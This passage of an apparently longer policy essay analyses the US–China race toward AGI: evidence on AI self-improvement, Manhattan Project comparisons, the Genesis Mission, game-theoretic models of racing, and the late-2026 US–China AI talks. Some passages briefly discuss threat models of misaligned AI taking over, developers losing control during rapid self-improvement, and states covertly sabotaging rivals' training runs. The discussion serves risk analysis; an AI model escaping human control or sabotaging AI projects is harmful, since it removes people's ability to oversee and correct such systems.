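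Cotra's steps also give a reason to doubt that the acceleration would continue automatically. If doubling the pace of progress takes roughly ten times as much effective labor, returns are diminishing steeply. The acceleration could still continue, because AI labor can grow much faster than a human workforce.

The question has divided both people who make money from AI and people who study it. In December 2026, Rhodium Group wrote that the "fundamental question" for American technology controls was whether full AI self-improvement would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. Rhodium describes self-improvement as a spectrum, since laboratories have used AI for years to write code and tune chips, and says full self-improvement is not yet possible but may be near. Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about what it would mean, and each company's view suits its business. Anthropic,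 like many hawks, believes that the United States has a limited time to use its advantage in computing power. Jensen Huang, the longtime head of Nvidia, and others consider self-improvement another step in the normal development of AI.

Rhodium doesn't say who is right, but it points out that the hawks, unexpectedly, think full self-improvement is dangerous enough that the United States should limit its own speed. They think the United States can risk slowing down only if controls also slow China.

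### Whether followers could keep up

As the table shows, much depends on whether followers can copy the leader. Rhodium expected China to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model within months, which suggests that the usual pattern was continuing. Anthropic explained the redactions in METR's report by saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers." This implies that rivals could copy at least part of what had made Anthropic faster.

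But followers can most easily copy what leaders release. They can't distill a model that a company uses only for its own research. Mowshowitz argues that this already matters, because the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when unreleased models are included. A rival would have to steal those models or rediscover the methods behind them.

A steady gap between public models would not prove that followers were keeping up, either. Suppose a follower starts six months behind, and the leader then doubles its pace while the follower does not. After a year, the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace, while the follower has made one year's progress. The leader passed the follower's current level nine months ago, so the gap in time has grown by only three months. People measure the gap so roughly that they could easily miss such a change in its first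 year.

### Chips, magnets and weapons

Self-improvement also has physical limits. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much of the credit. METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the faster progress, but a laboratory also needs computing power to test ideas. Tadepalli uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

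software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

Under this formula, a laboratory can double its pace by using 3.5 times as much labor with the same computing power, or by doubling both. A company whose researchers had more ideas to test would want to give them more chips, and Tadepalli calculates that counting those chips cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Because this argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, it gives a reason to doubt the 80 percent figure but does not provide a replacement.

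If Tadepalli is right, AI can't improve itself much faster than companies can add chips, which makes a sudden runaway lead less likely. This is only partly reassuring for China, because a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold Chinese laboratories back more than American ones.

China is better placed when an advantage in AI depends on manufacturing, as it would for the drone swarms and missile defenses described in the dominance doctrine. Rhodium describes China's control over supplies of critical raw materials, magnets and batteries as a "chokehold" that could slow American production of robots and other machines that use AI. An AI system might find substitutes or design a better factory, but workers would still have to build the factory. These limits do least to prevent a decisive advantage gained through cyberattacks, which don't require factories.

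Putting a technology into everyday use also takes time. Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics at Tufts University, recalls the economist Robert Solow's remark in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere "but in the productivity statistics." The productivity boom came in the next decade. Managers have to reorganize work around a new technology, and customers and regulators have to trust it. A better model can help with some of this, but having one doesn't settle who is liable when an automated diagnosis is wrong.

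Supporters of the race argument can reply that AI self-improvement doesn't depend on adoption across the economy. Only an AI company has to adopt AI for the process to begin, and AI companies adopt it faster than anyone. A leader that went on to develop a decisive weapon would not have to wait for other organizations, such as hospitals, to use its software. In that case, the share of the economy using AI would be the wrong measure.

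### Whether the past is a guide

Ding accepts part of this reply. He told the Senate intelligence committee that his argument was about economic growth and had "less bearing" on other ways AI could affect national security, and that it might be right to put innovation first when assessing military power (Ding 2023). His theory is therefore strongest against the economic form of premise 4, in which the first country to build AGI becomes the richest and strongest by having the best technology. It is little help in judging whether one laboratory could produce a weapon that disarms everyone else.

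Even for economic growth, three industrial revolutions are a small sample, though Ding adds a statistical comparison across a wider range of countries. Drezner objects that the theory works mainly in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. Ding answers that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many different fields mention a technology in their patents. This uncertainty is a smaller problem for AI than for most inventions, since supporters and critics of an AGI race mostly agree that AI will have uses nearly everywhere.

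Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Ding's account depends on a shortage of people who can fit a technology to a business. If AI agents could do that work, the country with the best models would also have the largest supply of engineers, so leading at the frontier would help it lead in diffusion. Ding's reply to the reviewers does not address this question.

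Earlier technologies helped improve themselves to some extent. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have long used computers to design better computers. These feedback loops took decades, which gave other countries time to learn from the leader. With AI, the loop might take months. A leader could then get far ahead before diffusion had much effect, but its advantage would be decisive only if it used its lead to stop others from catching up.

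## Does a mobilized rival call for a Manhattan Project?

Suppose, as the hawks claim, that Beijing has merged China's laboratories to reach AGI and that whoever reaches it first can stop everyone else from catching up. According to premise 5 of the race argument, only a race posture or a government megaproject could then keep the United States ahead.

The best support for the megaproject comes from a rough calculation. Epoch AI attributed 75 percent of the world's AI computing power to the United States in 2025. If five American companies split that equally, each would have 15 percent, the same as all of China. A China that pooled its chips would therefore match any one of them, while the five merged would have five times as much as the Chinese project. This overstates what either country would gain by pooling, since many of the chips serve customers, but a supporter could fairly say that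 Chinese mobilization would remove an American advantage that a merger could restore.

Washington could respond to a mobilized China by keeping chips away from the Chinese project, so a Manhattan Project is not the only option. Rhodium Group projects that under strict export controls, American companies would have twelve times as much computing power as Chinese companies in 2027. If five American companies split that equally, each would have more than twice as much as all Chinese companies together, even without merging.

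### What a megaproject could add

American AI companies have plenty of money by the standards of past federal programs. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or very roughly $35 billion today. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend that much every two and a half weeks in 2026. At that rate, they would match the cost of the whole Apollo program, around $300 billion in today's money, in about five months. A megaproject would therefore have to help in some way other than providing money, and people use the term for very different arrangements.

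| Form | What the government would do | What it would add to private spending |
|---|---|---|
| Long contracts | Promise to buy from existing companies for years | A reliable customer if investors lose confidence |
| Priority orders | Put its own orders for chips and power equipment first | Speed for the chosen companies, at other buyers' expense |
| Control of computing power | Take most of the chips that frontier training requires | Larger training runs, but fewer developers |
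| A merged secure laboratory | Bring the best researchers and models to a guarded site | Shared methods and better protection from theft |
| Nationalization | Own the companies outright | Full legal control, but no more chips |

The USCC proposed long-term contracts and priority orders. Priority orders move scarce chips and transformers from one American buyer to another without increasing the supply, so they help the national effort only if the government chooses better users than the market did.

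The government could also use its priority powers to centralize AI development without buying any companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the Defense Production Act lets the executive control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts. By taking most of the necessary computing power, the government could effectively ban frontier training outside its own project. Experts dispute whether a president could do this without approval from Congress or the courts.

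The merger of laboratories that Aschenbrenner predicted might provide less of a computing advantage than it seems. By the Chinchilla rule, four equal laboratories that pooled their chips could train a model only twice as large as each could train alone, on twice as much text. They might gain more from sharing methods, since each now hides its best ideas from the others.

### How well the atomic comparison fits

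In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a War on the Rocks article, Gibbons (2026) notes that analysts have compared AI to electricity, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that nuclear weapons seem to have become the preferred comparison. She thinks the comparison to the Manhattan Project in particular has had too little scrutiny.

The Manhattan Project had a defined product, and physicists had worked out the basic principles of fission before it began. Its main task was to produce enough uranium or plutonium and make it explode. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. AI developers have made enormous progress without one, so an AGI project could still succeed, but its managers would have trouble knowing how much work remained. Li (2025) argues in *America's Genesis Mission* that concentrating resources on a single breakthrough doesn't suit AI. Li works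 at a Beijing think tank, and China would benefit if Americans believed this, but Ball raised similar doubts about the USCC's proposal.

An AI project would be harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project was. The Army hid the bomb from the American public, though not from Soviet spies. AI companies sell their models to the public, and Gibbons quotes two experts who say nuclear weapons have no equivalent to such a release. A government could keep its newest model private, but it would struggle to hide the project itself. Katzke and Futerman think the scale of a superintelligence project would probably make secrecy impossible. Satellites, which didn't exist during the Manhattan Project, can photograph a giant data center under construction.

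The government also controlled the bomb's materials. It bought up uranium ore and built the plants that turned it into material for bombs. By contrast, private companies design AI chips, factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones, and customers in many countries already own them. The powers that Hastings-Woodhouse describes could give Washington a near-monopoly at home, but not abroad.

The German threat is the most awkward part of the comparison for supporters of the race argument. The United States was at war with Germany and feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. But the German program was small, and by 1942 the German army had given up on building a bomb quickly. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, the threat had largely subsided by the time the Manhattan Project got going. Americans didn't know that, and their caution was reasonable,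 much like Kuiken's advice to assume a Chinese surprise. But the project continued even after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. A megaproject justified by a rival's program may therefore continue after the evidence for that program is gone.

The Manhattan Project also had a clear finish, at least for its first stage. In July 1945 the scientists set off a bomb in the New Mexico desert, and nobody who saw it could doubt that it worked. AI systems keep passing difficult tests, but people still disagree about what would count as AGI. Without an agreed finish, a government couldn't declare victory and would find it hard to decide to stop paying.

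Stopping would be harder for economic reasons too. Tooze (2026) says in *Against historic normalization* that political economy separates AI from the Manhattan Project, since private profit and borrowed money drive today's development. Tooze repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash. A government that took over AI development would also take over an industry on which many investors had staked their savings.

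Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, finds the Manhattan Project comparison more useful. He thinks the atomic scientists' reasons for building something they knew was dangerous sound very much like those of AI developers today, and he concludes that people will almost certainly build superintelligence if it is feasible. If this argument about the builders' motives is right, dangerous AI will probably arrive with or without a government project, so the argument gives no particular reason to want one.

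### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an order calling for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project." The Energy Department, which inherited the bomb project's laboratories, is to combine supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI agents in one platform. Researchers would use it to test hypotheses and run automated laboratories. The order asks for a list of at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and does not set AGI as a goal.

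The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission started with 26 challenges. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, objected that the Manhattan Project "had one goal, not 26" and advised the department to choose fewer. By November 2026 there were 33, according to the department's *FACT SHEET* (2026), which also counted 297 research projects at 369 institutions. Spreading work this widely might be a good way to support science, since useful discoveries could come from anywhere, but it is the opposite of a crash program focused on one goal.

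The order provides no money and makes its work subject to available appropriations in seven places. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reports that both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November would allow about $468 million for Genesis-related work, which the four big technology companies spend in less than six hours. Companies have committed $2.5 billion in computing power and access to models. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that "we are limited by funding." Some of the public money may not be new. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, asked Gil about reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission, and Gil disputed them.

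Genesis is therefore not a megaproject in the sense used here, because it has neither a very large budget of its own nor legal priority over other buyers. The government also does not command the AI companies. Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "a new Manhattan Project" at Oak Ridge, where the original project enriched uranium, as he launched a session at which government scientists worked with OpenAI employees, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*.

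The order refers to a "race for global technology dominance" but never names China. Supporters name it more readily. Western Caucus' *Genesis Mission Letter One Pager*, a congressional summary, calls the mission necessary to win the AI race against China. *The Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes restoring American leadership against China as part of the administration's case. In their April 2026 *Letter to Secretary Wright in Support of the Genesis Mission*, House members wrote that the program "goes well beyond the Manhattan Project." Supporters thus use China to promote the program, but the program's main aim, to double American scientific productivity within a decade, would make just as much sense if China had no AI industry.

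### The Super Intelligence Force and early access to models

The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on October 4, 2026, sounds more like a project to build AGI, but its name means little more than "AI task force" in the administration's new vocabulary. Five days earlier, Trump had ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

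Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the force would reach out to consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. The force is supposed to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States leads in AI, but Trump did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The goal of leading implies that there are rivals, but it doesn't depend on what any of them is doing. As announced, the force is a committee, though it could one day run a megaproject, and having the intelligence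 director in charge would suit a secret one.

Early access to new models gives the government more practical power. Lawfare reported in October that an executive order from June had called for a voluntary framework under which officials could see top models up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system. Like most of Beijing's powers over its AI companies, these powers let officials delay or stop a product but don't help anyone build a better one. A government could want to inspect powerful models before their release even if China weren't racing.

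### Reasons for a central project that don't depend on China

Security is a better argument for a central project. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's finding that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing their models without government help. That state could be China, Russia or another country, and it would not need an AGI program of its own. Still, the government could help guard several companies' data centers without merging the companies.

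Safety is a stronger reason to centralize. A company that pauses to investigate a dangerous model may lose customers to one that doesn't, whereas a single project would have no domestic competitors. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, describes how such a project could use that freedom. Technical staff would report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Both engineers and leaders could start an emergency pause. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could block the project from training a new model.

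She also suggests adapting CRITIC, a system that American officials have used for urgent intelligence since 1959. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast warning would be valuable if a model began to behave dangerously during training, before anyone outside the laboratory knew it existed.

The third reason is accountability. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, because they make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people. But her comparison shows why government control might not help, since putting AGI under the White House could move those decisions from several unelected executives to one elected president. Polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with one person having sole authority over nuclear weapons.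 A board that could overrule the project's leaders would do more for accountability than government ownership alone.

### Reasons to keep development separate

Katzke and Futerman think a successful project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend. An AI system powerful enough to overcome a foreign superpower would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home, and a government in a race would build it quickly and in secret, without public input. A private company with such a system would be dangerous too. But as long as several companies have similar AI capabilities, none of them has that power, and the government can still regulate them all.

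They add that developers would be most likely to lose control of a superintelligence during the very rapid growth that a decisive advantage requires. So the assumption that makes a crash program seem necessary also implies that the program would be more dangerous. A pause system might reduce the danger, but only if people had time to use it.

A merged laboratory would be a single point of failure. One spy could steal the best ideas of every company, and one bad technical decision could set back the whole country. The Manhattan Project guarded against bad decisions by trying several ways to enrich uranium and more than one bomb design. When a gun-type plutonium bomb proved unworkable in 1944, its scientists switched to an implosion design that a small group had already been studying. An AGI project could also try several approaches at once, and Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a separate team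 for each approach to safety. But its managers would have to keep paying for approaches they thought would fail, whereas in a competitive industry a researcher with an unpopular idea can look for another employer or investor.

A merger would also have many of the same drawbacks for the United States as for China, including the loss of competitive pressure and months of work combining software and chips. Some researchers would leave rather than move to a guarded site. If the United States was ahead when the merger began, it could lose part of its lead while reorganizing.

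The government can get some of the benefits without these drawbacks by helping to protect model weights, inspecting models before release and requiring companies to report dangerous abilities. If Congress gave it the authority, it could also order all the companies to pause at once. A central project might carry out a pause more reliably, because its leaders would already control the chips. But that power would be hardest to use in a project founded to beat China. Hastings-Woodhouse wants leaders to be able to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly if they can't do it safely, and they would face more pressure to continue if China were more mobilized.

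## Racing against a rival who may not be racing

American officials have to decide how fast to build AI without knowing whether China is racing them. Racing could lead to a war or an AI system that nobody controls, and it might push Beijing into a contest it would otherwise have avoided. It can still look like the cautious choice, because a country that prepares for a contest that never comes seems to lose only money.

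A simple game shows how these risks affect the decision. Each government either races to superintelligence or holds back, and the table gives invented scores for how each of the four outcomes would turn out for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10 | −10 |
| United States races | 6 | −2 |

The United States does best if nobody races. Racing alone is worse than that because a hurried program is dangerous, but it is much better than letting China race alone. Let *p* be the chance that China races. (The earlier calculation used *p* for the chance that China gets to AGI first.) The expected scores are:

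- racing: 6(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 6 − 8*p*
- holding back: 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 10 − 20*p*

Racing is better only when *p* is above 1/3. In this version of the game, evidence about Chinese plans, budgets and price wars matters a great deal, because it could move an official's estimate of *p* across that threshold.

If racing alone is worth 14 instead of 6, racing scores 14 − 16*p* and beats holding back by a margin of 4 + 4*p*. That margin is positive for every *p*, so the United States should race even if it is certain that China won't. Someone who values racing alone this highly may talk about a mobilized China to persuade other people, but their own argument for racing doesn't depend on that claim.

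If China's scores mirror America's, the version with a 6 is what game theorists call a trust dilemma. Each country would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. The version with a 14 is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get −2 each, when they could have had 10 each by both holding back.

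### Which game the two countries are playing

Supporters of a race see a prisoner's dilemma, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who think this greatly overrates the prize for racing alone. They list five ways in which AGI could cause a catastrophe:

- AI with the wrong goals takes over.
- Whoever controls the AI uses it to seize power.
- A rival starts a war to stop the project.
- One disruption follows another until society breaks down.
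- People gradually hand so much over to well-behaved AI that they can't take it back.

These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to deal with the others.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give their opponents' reasons for valuing a fast program. AGI might cure diseases and make people richer, so it would be better to have it sooner. Researchers may also need more capable models to learn how to control such models. These are serious arguments, but neither depends on China.

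Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, starting from what supporters of a race believe. If superintelligence would let the United States disarm China, China has a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeds. They see three ways the United States might avoid an attack. China might not understand what is at stake, but then it isn't racing and the United States has nobody to beat. The United States might hide the project, which they consider unlikely to work. Or China might expect to win, but then the race is close and the United States has no time to be careful. China could also erase the American lead by stealing the research, and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

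The argument is weakest in assuming that China would risk a war with a nuclear power over some data centers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also warn of war but give reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the rival's program. They think war would become more likely if one country could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan and its chip factories.

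The United States might have to race even if the game is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate a trust dilemma with a score of 10 if both countries hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, racing is the better choice only if the chance that China races is above 8/9, compared with 1/3 in the game above. The threshold is higher mainly because they score holding back alone only one point below a race between both countries, a gap that a hawk who expects lasting Chinese domination would find far too small.

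They also describe a case in which a government would go ahead. The government believes that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will take the 10 percent risk. But in this example, going ahead removes the danger from China entirely. If it only cut the chance of China getting there first to 12 percent, the total risk would be 12 + (0.88 × 10) = 20.8 percent, slightly worse than holding back.

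### A race that American policy could start

So far *p* has not depended on American policy. Suppose instead that China has a 0.2 chance of racing if the United States holds back and a 0.8 chance if the United States races. Racing is then worth 6 − (8 × 0.8) = −0.4, and holding back is worth 10 − (20 × 0.2) = 6.

If the chance that China races is 0.2, the United States should hold back even if its own racing wouldn't affect that chance, so the Chinese reaction only makes racing a worse choice. In other cases the reaction changes which choice is better. If the chance is 0.4 whatever the United States does, racing is worth 2.8 and holding back is worth 2. If American racing raises the chance from 0.4 to 0.8, racing is worth −0.4, while holding back is still worth 2.

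The mistake would also be hard to recognize afterward. Once China has a 0.8 chance of racing, holding back is worth −6 and racing is worth −0.4, so racing looks wise. Officials who had started the race would see China mobilizing and conclude that they had been right about China all along.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who with Kristy Loke denied that China is racing, warns of this in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 book. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." But Amadori and colleagues quote a passage in which he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. He thinks this possibility makes the fiction so dangerous, since two governments that believe in such a prize might race for it only because each thinks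 the other has started.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the paper behind much of Transformer's account of technology lobbying, so the two are not independent sources. Rendall and colleagues rely on his work too, but add their own argument that, by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the US government has shown that it isn't consistently racing either.

There is little direct evidence of how American race talk affects Beijing. EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called for countries to cooperate on governing AI. A spokesperson would probably make such a call regardless of what the leadership was planning.

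Beijing's actions are more informative. China has responded to American chip controls by trying harder to make its own chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for H200s while it built up its own suppliers, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China was reacting to American policy, but it was pursuing self-reliance rather than AGI. Two years after the USCC called for an American Manhattan Project, there was still no known Chinese one. So talk alone doesn't seem to raise *p* from 0.2 to 0.8. An actual American megaproject might, but the US hasn't tried one.

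A hawk could argue instead that American racing would make China less likely to race, because a large American lead might persuade Beijing that racing was hopeless. If American racing cut the chance of China racing from 0.3 to 0.1, racing would come out ahead, 5.2 to 4. But the atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent, because Stalin sped up the Soviet program after the United States used the bomb in 1945.

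### Sabotage instead of speed

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 policy paper by Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to stop a rival without outrunning it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement weeks earlier that America must win the AI war. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, the three worry that officials in a race would accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind.

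*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an alternative to a US megaproject, a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by secretly spoiling its training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centers. A government that expected this would have less reason to try for dominance.

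In the game, a credible threat of sabotage makes it less attractive to race alone and less disastrous to hold back alone. If the threat raised America's score for holding back alone from −10 to −3, and nothing else changed, racing would be the better choice only when *p* was above 0.8.

That assumes sabotage works and doesn't start a war. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and cite Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's article *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Sabotage would also make a false belief about China more dangerous. A government that wrongly thinks it is in a race may waste money and take risks with its own technology, but one that wrongly thinks it has found a secret AGI project may attack a data center that serves hospitals and factories.

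### What the winner would do next

Gwern asks supporters of a race what the United States would do after winning it. If it builds AGI a year or two before China and does nothing to stop the Chinese program, China will probably have AGI before long too. The United States was in this position from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had atomic bombs, and it did not use them to prevent a Soviet one.

To make the lead permanent, the United States would have to shut down China's AI program by force or the threat of force. Few American politicians who talk about winning say they would do this. If they wouldn't, racing alone is worth much less than its supporters assume.

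Aschenbrenner's answer is the deal described earlier, in which China would accept limits on the technology in return for some of its benefits. The United States would also promise not to interfere in China's affairs, according to a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes China would neither attack before the Americans finished nor resist afterward. The promise would also be hard to believe, because the US government could break it without fear of the consequences.

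For David Sacks, winning meant having the most customers. In that sense, the answer to Gwern's question is simply that the winner sells more chips and models, which a country can do without being first to superintelligence.

### Late starts, hidden projects and time for safety

Holding back would be a terrible gamble if the United States discovered a Chinese race only when it was too late to catch up. Let *d* be the chance that it would find out in time to join the race and score −2 instead of −10. Racing from the start then pays only if

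*p* > 1 / (3 − 2*d*)

The threshold stays at 1/3 if there is no chance of a timely warning, but rises to 1/2 if the chance is even and to 2/3 if it is three-quarters. Getting better at detecting a Chinese project would therefore make waiting safer, even if nobody learned anything new about Beijing's intentions.

A hawk who expects AI to improve itself within months will set *d* close to zero. But China would have to gather many scarce chips, which would take time and be hard to hide. Even if the US government started late, the country might not, because American companies already lead. However, if the United States rejected a megaproject while its companies continued at full speed, Beijing might not see that as restraint.

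An agreement between the two countries would need a way to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman point out that inspections don't have to be perfect in a trust dilemma, because each country wants to hold back as long as it is reasonably confident that the other will. But they also describe a problem that has prevented many arms treaties, which is that inspectors must see enough to confirm that a country is keeping its word without learning its military secrets. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to check than most uses of AI, since it would need enormous data centers that satellites can see, and inspectors could also rely on whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices in the chips.

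This argument was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Katzke and Futerman admitted that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make a project harder to spot. METR has since found that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain Anthropic's faster progress, so an inspector who only counted data centers could have missed much of that speedup. Rendall and colleagues expect that developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make a lasting ban very hard to enforce.

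The reply that appeals most to people worried about AI safety is Aschenbrenner's, that a long lead gives the leader time to be careful. This is a good reason to prefer a long lead to a short one, but the leader has to be willing to use the time, and one who treats every delay as a threat to the lead will never think it is long enough. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September 2026, when American companies were ahead, Trump resisted further safeguards on the grounds that the country might lose its lead because of them.

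Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing safety methods with China instead. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even competitors have a reason to share safety methods. AI is a harder case, because a method that makes a model reliably follow instructions may also make it more useful to an army.

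### The talks of late 2026

Washington and Beijing have begun to discuss some of these dangers. On September 24, China's commerce ministry announced that the two governments had held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to the White House that week, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

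*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except for the name they give the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue." According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence." The American name makes the talks sound more ambitious than they are, since the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

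Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems." But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

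Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global rules that might hold AI back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

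None of these commitments limits how fast either country develops AI. Both could keep humans in charge of their weapons and still race to AGI. But the talks could make a race less dangerous. Shared testing methods might help whichever country builds AGI first keep control of it, and a working incident channel would make each side less likely to mistake the other's accident for an attack.

The competition has continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC after the meeting that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American labs to stay ahead, but that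 this had no bearing on the agreement about military decisions. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
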